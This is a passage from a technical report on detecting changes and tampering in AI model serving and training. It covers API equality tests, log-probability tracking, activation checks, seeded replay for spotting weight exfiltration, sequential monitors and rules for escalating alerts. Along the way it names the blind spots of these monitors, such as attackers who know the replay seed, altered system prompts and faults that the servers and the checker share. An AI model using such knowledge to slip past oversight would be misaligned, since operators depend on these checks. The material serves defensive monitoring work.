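Here r and r′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, a and a′ are two API answers to it, and k measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their tokens match. Suppose that two reference answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If a reference answer and an API answer also match at 20 on average, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 15, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10.

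To judge whether an MMD of 10 is large, the tester can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of 10 or more, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same. When the models are the same, this test has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each test used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with answers limited to 50 tokens. They changed the models by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a change, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights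 from 32-bit ones.

The test also flagged a Llama model more than half the time after 42 steps of further training on computer code, even though the prompts were still Wikipedia passages. A tester may therefore detect a change without guessing its subject. When Gao and colleagues swapped one model for another, the test always detected the swap, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75%.

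In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one provider) that offered Llama models, and flagged 11. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so they would expect about 0.3 false alarms across the 31 endpoints. Each audit cost less than a dollar, even at the most expensive endpoint. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, is a cofounder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclosed the connection and published their code, so others can repeat the audit.

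A flagged endpoint does not necessarily perform worse. On programming tasks, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their success rates differed. An endpoint can also pass the test while serving something other than the model it claims to serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer a well-known company's model. The test's results mostly agreed with those of a second method of identifying models, but according to the study, a pass doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

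### Tracking log probabilities

Sampling ten 50-token answers to each of 25 prompts is affordable for an occasional audit but expensive every hour. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These reveal changes that are hard to detect from the text alone. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% one week and 60% the next, it will answer "yes" most of the time in both weeks, and a tester would need a few hundred answers to notice the difference. But a few requests may be enough to show that the log probability has moved from −0.36 to −0.51.

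Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. They repeat the request several times in each of two periods and average the log probability of each token that appears in the results. Their test statistic is the average difference between the periods:

S = (1/m) × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

In this formula, pᵢ and qᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods, and m is the number of tokens. Log probabilities also fluctuate because of rounding, so the researchers again shuffle the results between the periods to see how large S gets by chance.

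The sensitivity test used 290 altered copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each copy was made by training a model a little further, setting some of its weights to zero or adding random noise. The table gives the AUC (area under the curve) of three methods. The AUC is the chance that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than one with an unaltered model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

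| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Model equality testing looks much weaker on this benchmark than in its developers' experiments, mainly because many of the changes tested are tiny. Log probabilities could reveal a single step of additional training. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of training that needs fewer resources and changes the model far less per step. The researchers designed both the benchmark and the best-performing method, but the result is more convincing because they used an arbitrary prompt rather than one suited to the changes.

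The biggest obstacle is access. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If their logits differ by g and the temperature is T, the software picks the leading one with probability

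p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Suppose a small change to the weights turns an exact tie into a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50% to only 50.25%, which is very hard to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces one.

To find such prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs in the study. The study reports accuracy similar to that of log-probability methods, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that uses only text. It also includes a trial of the test on 131 live endpoints.

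Frequent sampling can still miss rare or brief changes. The 2025 tracker compares the latest 24 hourly responses with the 24 before them. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as the routing error at Anthropic did at first, there is an 82% chance (0.992²⁴) that it affects none of the latest 24. A change that lasts only a few hours, like the edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, would affect only a few of them.

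### What an outsider can conclude

When a developer has published a model's weights, a tester can run them and compare their answers with an API's, but the tester has to use the right settings. Gao and colleagues ran the Llama weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, since both are common, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer has the weights, so the tester has to use an earlier sample from the same API as the reference. A significant difference then means that something changed between the two dates, but the tester cannot infer from it which version is correct. Someone who first sampled Sonnet 4 on 31 August 2025, when Anthropic was sending 16% of the model's requests to the wrong servers, would have used the faulty service as the baseline. The test would then have flagged Anthropic's repair in September as the change.

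The tester could compare the two versions on tasks with known answers, but as the Claude cases showed, detecting a modest drop in quality takes thousands of tasks. Even after finding a clear drop, the tester would not know whether the developer had approved the change. A developer could help by publishing a sample of answers when it releases a model, because model equality testing needs only samples, not the weights.

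The longest public record of such monitoring has the same limitation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sampled 189 endpoints hourly, for more than four months in all, and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed any case. Each suspected change could have come from new weights, a new GPU or a different system prompt. In one case the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, so the researchers suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer.

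Customers have few alternatives to statistical tests. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against that provider.

### Checking the model's internal calculations

An operator has the weights, so it can rerun an answer and compare the calculations behind it as well as the text. A mathematical proof that the server ran the right model would be the strongest conceivable check, but such proofs take far too long to produce. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs 986 seconds to produce a proof for each token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

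TOPLOC is a check that takes less computation. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations. Every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer and compresses them into a 258-byte record. A verifier with the same weights later runs the question and finished answer through the model and compares its own activations with the record. This is quicker than generating the answer because the verifier can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time.

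Rounding alone would change an ordinary hash, so TOPLOC uses the largest activations, which rounding affects least, and tolerates small differences. It rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude) or if the finer digits differ too much on average.

| Comparison | Values with a different exponent, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs | At most 20 |
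| Same model with different software for the attention step | At most 28 |
| Same model with an added instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after examining the same error figures, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new data. The comparison of GPUs also used only 400 prompts. Even if the thresholds had been fixed in advance, 400 prompts without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.75%, or 7,500 per million answers. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small edits to a prompt and slight additional training are much harder to detect, and that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations is narrow.

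*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a use of TOPLOC outside the laboratory. Its developers trained a model with the help of strangers' computers, and used TOPLOC to check that these computers had run the right model. The verifier can check a random sample of the batches of answers instead of every batch, because the strangers cannot know which ones it will check.

The verifier needs the weights and a powerful GPU, which rules out most customers. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cryptographic record that a small computer could check without rerunning the model, but the provider would still have to produce that record.

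TOPLOC also does not check how the software picked each token, only that the activations fit the resulting text. In 2025, a compiler bug in the picking step made Anthropic's servers drop the most likely token, so TOPLOC would probably have missed it.

### Replaying answers with the same random seed

Karvonen and colleagues check the picking step too. The software's random choices come from a seed, a number from which a computer generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. In a common method, the software uses the seed to calculate a number gᵢ for each token i and picks the token with the highest total:

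scoreᵢ = logitᵢ + T × gᵢ

A trusted machine with the same weights, settings and seed calculates the same gᵢ, so it should pick the same token. If it doesn't, the verifier subtracts its score for the server's token from its highest score. If the verifier gives "cat" 7.31 and "dog" 7.30, and the server returned "dog", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the verifier instead gave the server's token 4.00, the gap would be 3.31 and rounding would be a poor explanation.

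In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). A version that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens, but like TOPLOC it doesn't check the step that picks each token. If the weights are public, customers can also use replay at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect.

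A match rate of 98% still leaves many differences that tampering did not cause. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed untampered answers from four open models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of the tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of the answers contained at least one different token. An operator who investigated every answer with a mismatch would spend most of their time on rounding errors.

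*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes how an operator could run replay as a permanent service. The API server logs each question and answer with the seed and the exact version of the model and code. A trusted, isolated machine replays a random selection, and the security team investigates large discrepancies. The researchers designed this to detect a compromised server that leaks the model's weights through its answers. They note that the equipment for detecting malicious activity and faults is "nearly identical", because both make a server's output differ from the trusted machine's.

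These tests can also detect serving bugs, which are common, whereas known attacks are rare. An operator can therefore expect some benefit from the equipment even if nobody ever attacks. For example, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers at Anthropic, replaying 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have included about eight of the misrouted ones. But either an attack or a bug can trigger an alarm, so the security team still needs the deployment records and access logs to tell which it was.

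Replay can miss a fault that the trusted machine shares with the servers. If both run the same faulty compiler, the trusted machine may reproduce the bug and report a match. Using different hardware and software reduces this risk but produces more harmless differences between the outputs. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from two types of GPU as normal for one mixture-of-experts model, a small change in sampling temperature became harder to detect. Replay can also miss an altered system prompt. If the log records the altered prompt as part of the input, the trusted machine will reproduce the altered answer, so the operator has to check the prompt separately against the approved copy.

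The false-alarm rate of this system is unclear. For one Qwen model, the abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The rate seems to apply to single tokens. If errors were independent, an honest 500-token answer would contain at least one falsely flagged token 99% of the time at the higher rate and 5% of the time at the lower one.

### False alarms over months of monitoring

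Even a well-calibrated test causes trouble when an operator repeats it often enough. Suppose an operator checks a model once a day with a test that has a 1% false-alarm rate. If nothing changes all year and the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%

and the operator should expect three or four. With hourly checks of 189 endpoints, a 1% rate would produce more than 16,000 false alarms a year. This is why Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also high in absolute terms. Such a strict rule avoids most false alarms but probably misses small changes, and it comes with no guaranteed error rate.

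A standard correction for repeated testing is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of any false alarm in a year would run each daily test at a rate of 0.01/365, or about 0.003%. The operator has to decide in advance how long to monitor. The daily tests also don't combine evidence across days, so a small difference that persists for months may never trigger an alarm.

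An e-process solves both problems. It is a running score E₁, E₂, … that is never negative and, as long as nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the operator decides to stop. The money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or unfavourable games behaves this way. If the gambler becomes very rich, the games were probably favourable, and a very high score is similarly evidence that the model has changed.

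Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often this can happen by luck:

P(sup Eₜ ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

The term "sup Eₜ" is the highest level the score ever reaches, however long the monitoring lasts. With α = 0.005, the threshold 1/α is 200, and the probability of ever reaching it by luck is at most 0.5%. To see why, suppose the operator stops as soon as the score reaches 200. If that happened in more than 1 in 200 runs, those runs alone would raise the expected score above its limit of 1.

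Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied this to replayed answers in October 2026. After each answer, the monitor multiplies its score by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer is suspicious, meaning that it contains a mismatch that rounding does not easily explain, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers are suspicious, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must set before it receives the answer. For example, with q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. If 10% of answers are suspicious, as expected, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no upward trend. If the share rises to 40%, the score will typically pass 200 after about 20 answers. The real monitor adjusts λ as it goes and averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch.

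The researchers used 250 honest answers per model to set up the monitor and drew 1,000 random streams of 250 answers each from recorded data. They aimed for a total false-alarm probability of at most 1%, half of which allows for errors in estimating q. No honest stream set off the monitor's alarm, but the streams reuse a limited set of answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials. At least 98% of the honest streams set off a different alarm, which triggers at the first token classed as dangerous under a rule proposed by Rinberg and colleagues. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine results over time, so this shows only that the simplest way of using their rule fails.

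When a simulated attacker did not know the seed, the e-process raised an alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It was much less reliable when the attacker knew the seed, and on one of the four models it detected no attacks within 250 answers, so operators should protect the seed as well as the weights. Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a real change.

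The 1% limit depends on what the researchers call calibration transfer, the assumption that future honest answers will produce suspicious mismatches no more often than estimated during calibration. This requires the same model, the same serving hardware and software, and a similar mix of questions. An approved compiler update or a surge of customers asking a new kind of question could raise the mismatch rate and set off an alarm, which would be a benign true positive.

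Operators update their serving software often, and after each update they may have to recalibrate the monitor and start again from a score of 1. Each restart brings a new 1% risk of a false alarm, so with monthly restarts the chance of at least one within a year can reach about 11%. An operator with 100 groups of servers, each with its own monitor, could have one false alarm on average even if it never restarts any of the monitors.

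## How often an alarm has an innocent cause, and when to escalate

Studies of security teams count alerts on ordinary computer networks, and a Microsoft study counts faults in AI services. None of them reports how often suspected tampering with AI systems had an innocent cause, so an operator can only estimate that from these related figures. The figures also measure different things, since an alert may be false or may correctly flag something harmless, and only a few alerts become confirmed incidents.

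### Alerts on ordinary networks

The most detailed measurement comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts from the centre's network monitor and sorted the roughly 14 million from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

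| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Correct report of permitted or harmless activity (benign true positive) | At least 48.9% |
| Failed attack | 27.4% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% |

The largest group of benign true positives came from security tests that the centre had hired outside companies to run. The analysts also found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts for no documented reason. Some belonged to scanners that other departments had installed without properly telling the security team. The breakdown has no row for false positives in the strict sense, but some of the unknown alerts are probably false positives.

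The 0.01% is a share of alerts, not of attacks. Only three attacks succeeded in this period, and they set off 1,114 alerts. A single intruder, who broke into a database server and used it to scan other machines, set off 1,101 of them. Someone else used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency and set off one alert, on a day with 24,921 alerts. The figure therefore depends mostly on how many alerts each intruder sets off.

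The monitor also missed attacks. Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners noticed two of the four, and other people or tools noticed the rest. One of the four was an earlier case of cryptocurrency mining, and after it the team wrote the rule that caught the later case.

These numbers come from one research centre with a partly open network, where legitimate users connect from all over the world. A closed training cluster would probably see far fewer failed attacks from outside. The study also covers only network alerts, so it can't show how often an alert about changed weights or prompts has an innocent cause.

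The false-positive rate of security alerts is often quoted as 99%. The figure comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people in seven security teams. One lead analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." The researchers concluded that most of these were benign true positives. In the survey, one participant reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in 200. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, cites the study for "false-positive rates approaching 99%", but the study did not measure that rate.

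Two examples from the interviews show why the distinction matters. A furniture seller's monitoring tool raised an alarm about a database attack whenever the company sold a "drop table", because that is also a command that deletes data. This was a false positive, and a better rule would prevent it. Another tool correctly reported outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly kept. A list of accepted exceptions would reduce those alerts, but making the tool more accurate would not. For an AI operator, the equivalent is a list of approved changes that the monitoring program can read.

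### Incidents in AI services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It compares generative AI services, such as the one that gives customers access to GPT models, with the company's other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
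| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people reported | 6.6% | 4.8% |

Combining the two AI rates gives a false-alarm rate of about 9%. This is much lower than the share of harmless alerts at the supercomputing centre, partly because the two studies count different things. A typical Microsoft monitor opens an incident when, for example, more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, and by then something has usually gone wrong. The other 91% or so of alarms were real problems, but not necessarily malicious ones.

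Chen and colleagues analysed the causes only of severe incidents that had a detailed explanation, and excluded false alarms. They attributed 27.2% of these incidents to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to bugs in code, 14.1% to customers' use of the service and 12.7% to errors in operation. Misconfigurations, which they attributed mainly to human mistakes, and errors in operation together made up about 26%.

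None of the five categories is tampering. This supports the view that tampering is rare, but we cannot tell how rare, because Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish the number of incidents. Staff may also have recorded security breaches in a different system, or filed an unexplained change under configuration. The data ends in early 2024, when 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the false-alarm rates may have changed since.

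About a fifth of the severe incidents ended without any repair. So it is common for an odd signal to go away on its own, and an investigator can infer little about the cause when one does.

### Why most flags are wrong when tampering is rare

In an invented example, an operator sees 20,000 anomalies a year, and four of them are tampering. A detector flags 90% of the tampering and 2% of everything else. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged anomaly is tampering:

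P(tampering | flag) = P(flag | tampering) × P(tampering) / P(flag)

On average, the detector flags 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 cases of tampering and 0.02 × 19,996 ≈ 400 innocent anomalies a year. Although the detector is accurate, only 3.6 of about 404 flags, or 0.9%, are tampering, because innocent anomalies outnumber tampering by about 5,000 to one.

The operator then runs a second, equally accurate check on the flagged cases, with errors independent of the first check's. It flags 90% of the 3.6 tampering cases, leaving 3.24, and 2% of the 400 innocent ones, leaving 8. The probability that a case flagged by both checks is tampering is 3.24 / 11.24, or about 29%. Staff have 11 cases to investigate each year instead of 404. But requiring both flags misses 19% of the tampering, compared with 10% when one flag is enough.

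Since nobody knows the base rate, an operator should see how much the answer depends on it.

| Cases of tampering per 20,000 anomalies | Probability after one flag | Probability after two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (one every two and a half years) | 0.09% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 29% |
| 40 | 8% | 80% |

Specific evidence about a case can matter more than the general rate at which alarms have innocent causes. Unexplained administrator accounts on training servers are much rarer than rises in training loss, and a larger share of them probably result from tampering.

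### Checks that share a cause

The probability of tampering rises from 0.9% to 29% only if innocent events that set off the first check are no more likely than others to set off the second. Suppose instead that a quarter of the 400 innocent flags come from approved compiler updates, which always set off both checks. The second check then flags all 100 of those and 6 (2%) of the other 300. The probability of tampering after two flags falls to 3.24 / 109.24, or about 3%.

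Two tests of a model's outputs are likely to raise false alarms together, because a new GPU or software version affects both. A record of who changed which file is a better second check, since faulty hardware doesn't create an entry in it. But an intruder with administrator rights over both the server and its logs could defeat the output test and the file record at once.

Language models that review their own work have a similar problem. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had a model reconsider its verdict on an alert within the same conversation. It corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. When the model asked itself checking questions, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The models often reinterpreted the evidence they already had instead of looking for more. When a separate model judged a proposed verdict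 together with a written challenge to it, it corrected 31 wrong verdicts and made no correct ones wrong.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a way to combine many weak signals about the same person, machine or job. Each new signal raises a risk score r:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Here w is the weight of the signal. Two signals with a weight of 0.5 give a risk of 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. The system reduces the weight of rules that fire often. In the version Canale recommends, a rule that fires 90 times a day is weighted at a tenth of its raw score. If one of the two signals came from such a rule, the combined risk would be about 0.53 and the system would not send an alert.

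The experiments used a simulated company with 26 types of attack, including unreviewed changes to production software and theft of model weights. The score also spread to linked accounts and machines, which raised the share of attacks found across several systems from 62% to 81%, with at most ten false positives a day. The simulation had unusually complete records, so these are best-case results. The formula also treats signals as independent, and the discount for frequent rules would not help if one software update set off three rules that are normally quiet.

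### Triage by language models

Published results for language models classifying alerts range from nearly perfect to poor, depending largely on the test. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly on one public dataset and 97.1% on another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 96% and 88.57%. The second dataset had only 35 alerts, 30 of them false positives, so a program that called every alert false would have scored 86%. Each model detected four of the five real threats, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

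Tsegai and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model received an alert and had to search the records for evidence itself. They used 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, 225 of them related to the attack. Five common designs missed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack-related alerts. Four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack-related alerts for which their searches returned nothing. A search may return nothing only because the model searched the wrong log or the wrong hour.

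The researchers' own design, AIDA, requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. This is a large improvement on the other designs, but the benchmark is easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts, without escalating any harmless ones, by escalating only the alerts from those two rules.

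Attacks also make up 18% of the alerts in this test, a much larger share than at the supercomputing centre. AIDA passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%, calculated from the published scores. If it performed equally well where one alert in 10,000 was an attack, fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on would be attacks, though analysts would still have far fewer alerts to read.

In Canale's simulation, a language model removed about 90% of the false positives it was given, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. If this model served as the second check in the invented example above, the probability of tampering would rise from 0.9% to only about 5% or 6%, and the model would dismiss between one and two of the 3.6 cases.

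The results improved when a fixed policy limited what the model could decide. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went directly to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. It then dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge in three simulated companies, and four in three new ones. The complete system kept 61% of all attacks in the first three companies and 57% in the new ones, but found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it. This single-author study used little real data. On the one real network log, the system's methods only once found the known intruders within the limit of ten false positives a day.

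These results support letting a language model gather evidence and rank alerts, but an operator should not let it close an alert about weights, prompts or access rights on its own. A model that escalates every alert it can't explain takes up more analyst time but is much less likely to miss an attack.

### Deciding when to pause

A low probability of tampering can still justify a pause if the possible harm is large enough. If p is the probability of tampering, H the harm that a pause would prevent and C the cost of the pause, then pausing is worthwhile when

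p × H > C

Suppose a pause costs $60,000 in idle machines and delay, and would prevent $10 million in damage if the tampering is real. The pause breaks even at a 0.6% chance of tampering, so a single flag, which puts the chance at 0.9%, justifies it. If the pause would prevent only $1 million in damage, it breaks even at 6%, and a single flag is not enough.

A quick second check may still be better than an immediate pause. Pausing for all 404 flags would cost about $24 million a year. Pausing only for the 11 that both checks flag would cost about $0.7 million, but the operator would miss another 0.36 cases a year, with expected damage of $3.6 million. The second check has to finish within minutes, because an intruder can copy weights or passwords while staff wait for the result. If it takes hours, the operator should pause first.

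Some responses are less disruptive than stopping a run, so a weaker suspicion is enough to justify them. Staff can revoke a suspicious account's credentials, block outbound traffic, or move customers to servers running a known version of the model.

**Staff should save the evidence before they restart anything.** A restart erases memory, and automatic repair can replace altered code. The operator should copy the process memory, the loaded files, the latest checkpoint and the access logs to a system that the affected team can't edit, and keep them long enough for the investigation. At the supercomputing centre, investigations after an attack took 53 days on average, so logs deleted after 30 days could disappear before the investigation ends. Alert records were missing for two of the 11 attacks that Yang and colleagues studied.

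**An innocent explanation needs a named cause and a deadline.** To close an alert as a bad deployment, for example, the responder should name the deployment and show that it could have produced the signal on the affected machines at that time. If nobody can do this by the deadline, the case goes to the next level. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is one example of a deadline, but a slow change in answer quality may reasonably take a day to explain.

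A field experiment gives some support for asking analysts to explain the cause of an alarm. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 security analysts six real cases from their own workplace. Of the 72 verdicts, 60 were right, but only 22 came with a correct explanation. In a case of permitted developer traffic, 11 analysts correctly called the alarm false, but only one could explain why.

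Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have been right two thirds of the time. People can get used to giving that answer without investigating, and they will then give it for the rare real attack too. But the analysts had only about five minutes per case, and some may have understood more than they wrote down. Moosmann and colleagues studied only one company and do not claim that the result applies elsewhere.

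**The operator has to decide in advance who may stop a run.** An analyst at an outside security company told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down a customer's communications. An on-call engineer at an AI company might be in the same position if only a research director can pause an expensive run. The engineer should be able to pause it alone, with a named deputy for nights and holidays. Restarting is less urgent, so the operator can require approval from someone outside the team that owns the run, which also prevents a saboteur on that team from approving it.

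An operator could write these rules down as follows.

| What staff know | What they do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One check raised a flag, and a named, approved change explains it | Record the change and close the alert | On-call engineer |
| One check raised a flag, and nobody has explained it | Save the evidence, run an independent check and start the deadline | On-call engineer |
| Two independent checks raised flags, or the deadline has passed | Pause the job and open a security case | On-call engineer, without further approval |
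| An unknown administrator account exists, or someone has altered a log | Cut off access at once and search other systems | Security lead, or on-call engineer if the lead does not answer |
| Staff have found and removed the cause | Compare the restored system with the approved version, then restart | Someone outside the team that owns the run |

Under such rules, OpenAI's responders would have paused the run on 27 June.

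### General guidance and guidance for AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's SP 800-61 Revision 3 (Nelson et al.) covers cybersecurity incidents in general. Its definition of an incident also fits an altered prompt or checkpoint. Its criteria for setting priorities help an operator estimate H, but not p, the probability that an odd answer or loss spike comes from tampering.

Zhang and colleagues argue that applications built on language models need their own monitoring and incident response, because their faults often produce no clear error. They list 14 kinds of threat and the records that could reveal each one. They class tampering with telemetry as data poisoning and put gradual drift in a model's behaviour in a separate category. An investigator can use the list to decide which logs to collect before an incident.

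The proposal is a position paper by university researchers, not official guidance, although its categories follow a forthcoming technical reference from Singapore. It does not cover attacks during training, so it would not help with a case like the one at ByteDance. An operator can use the general guidance to organise the response and the AI list to choose the telemetry, but has to write its own rules for training runs.

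Security products have started to include alerts for AI systems. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious AI Dataset Label Modification* describes an alert triggered when an account that does not normally edit training labels changes them. The tool learns normal behaviour over 30 days. The company rates the alert as low severity and recommends checking both the account and the accuracy of the labels.

The low rating makes sense for the average customer, because a new employee on the labelling team could easily set off the alert. It is too low for an operator whose next large training run will use the dataset. That operator should raise the severity and find out which models have already been trained on the changed labels. An insider who edits labels every day would not set off the alert, because those edits would be normal for the account.

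### The case for and against escalating early

People who favour early escalation can point to the 2013 breach at Target, an American retailer, in which hackers stole customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's new security software detected the malware and that the team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

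The main argument against escalating early is that staff can't give every alert proper attention. After automatic blocking, the supercomputing centre still had about 13,000 alerts a day that might need a person. Spending one minute on each would take a team of nine 217 hours of work a day. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 12 of the 20 practitioners agreed that the number of alerts from intrusion detection tools was overwhelming, and four disagreed. An engineer at one outside security company said analysts there raised many alarms with customers to be on the safe side. This protects the analyst from blame, but the customer may learn to ignore the warnings.

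The evidence on alert fatigue is mixed. An earlier interview study found that security staff did not regard false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many analysts do not count benign true positives as false. Analysts still have to examine these alerts. The problem gets worse as a company grows. When Canale simulated a company ten times as large with the same limit of ten false positives a day, the share of attacks found fell by half.

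Lost computing time is a fairly weak reason not to pause training after an alarm. A job that saves checkpoints regularly loses little work when staff pause it, and large runs stop for ordinary faults every few hours anyway, as Meta's did. Stopping a public service is more disruptive, so the operator should have a known-good version ready to take over.

Escalating early makes most sense for steps that take little effort, such as saving evidence, telling another team and running a second check. Pausing training or serving needs stronger evidence or a larger possible harm. An operator that uses one threshold for every alert will either exhaust its staff or leave its most valuable systems exposed.

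The operator needs to know the error rates of its own checks to set these thresholds well. Auditing closed alerts is useful but slow. If auditors re-examine 300 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no tampering, the share of closed alerts that involved tampering could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a share above 0.02% would take about 15,000 alerts. The operator can learn more quickly by planting harmless changes, such as an unapproved line in the prompt of a test server, without warning the staff on duty. If the staff find 27 of 30 planted changes, their detection rate is about 90% for changes of that kind.
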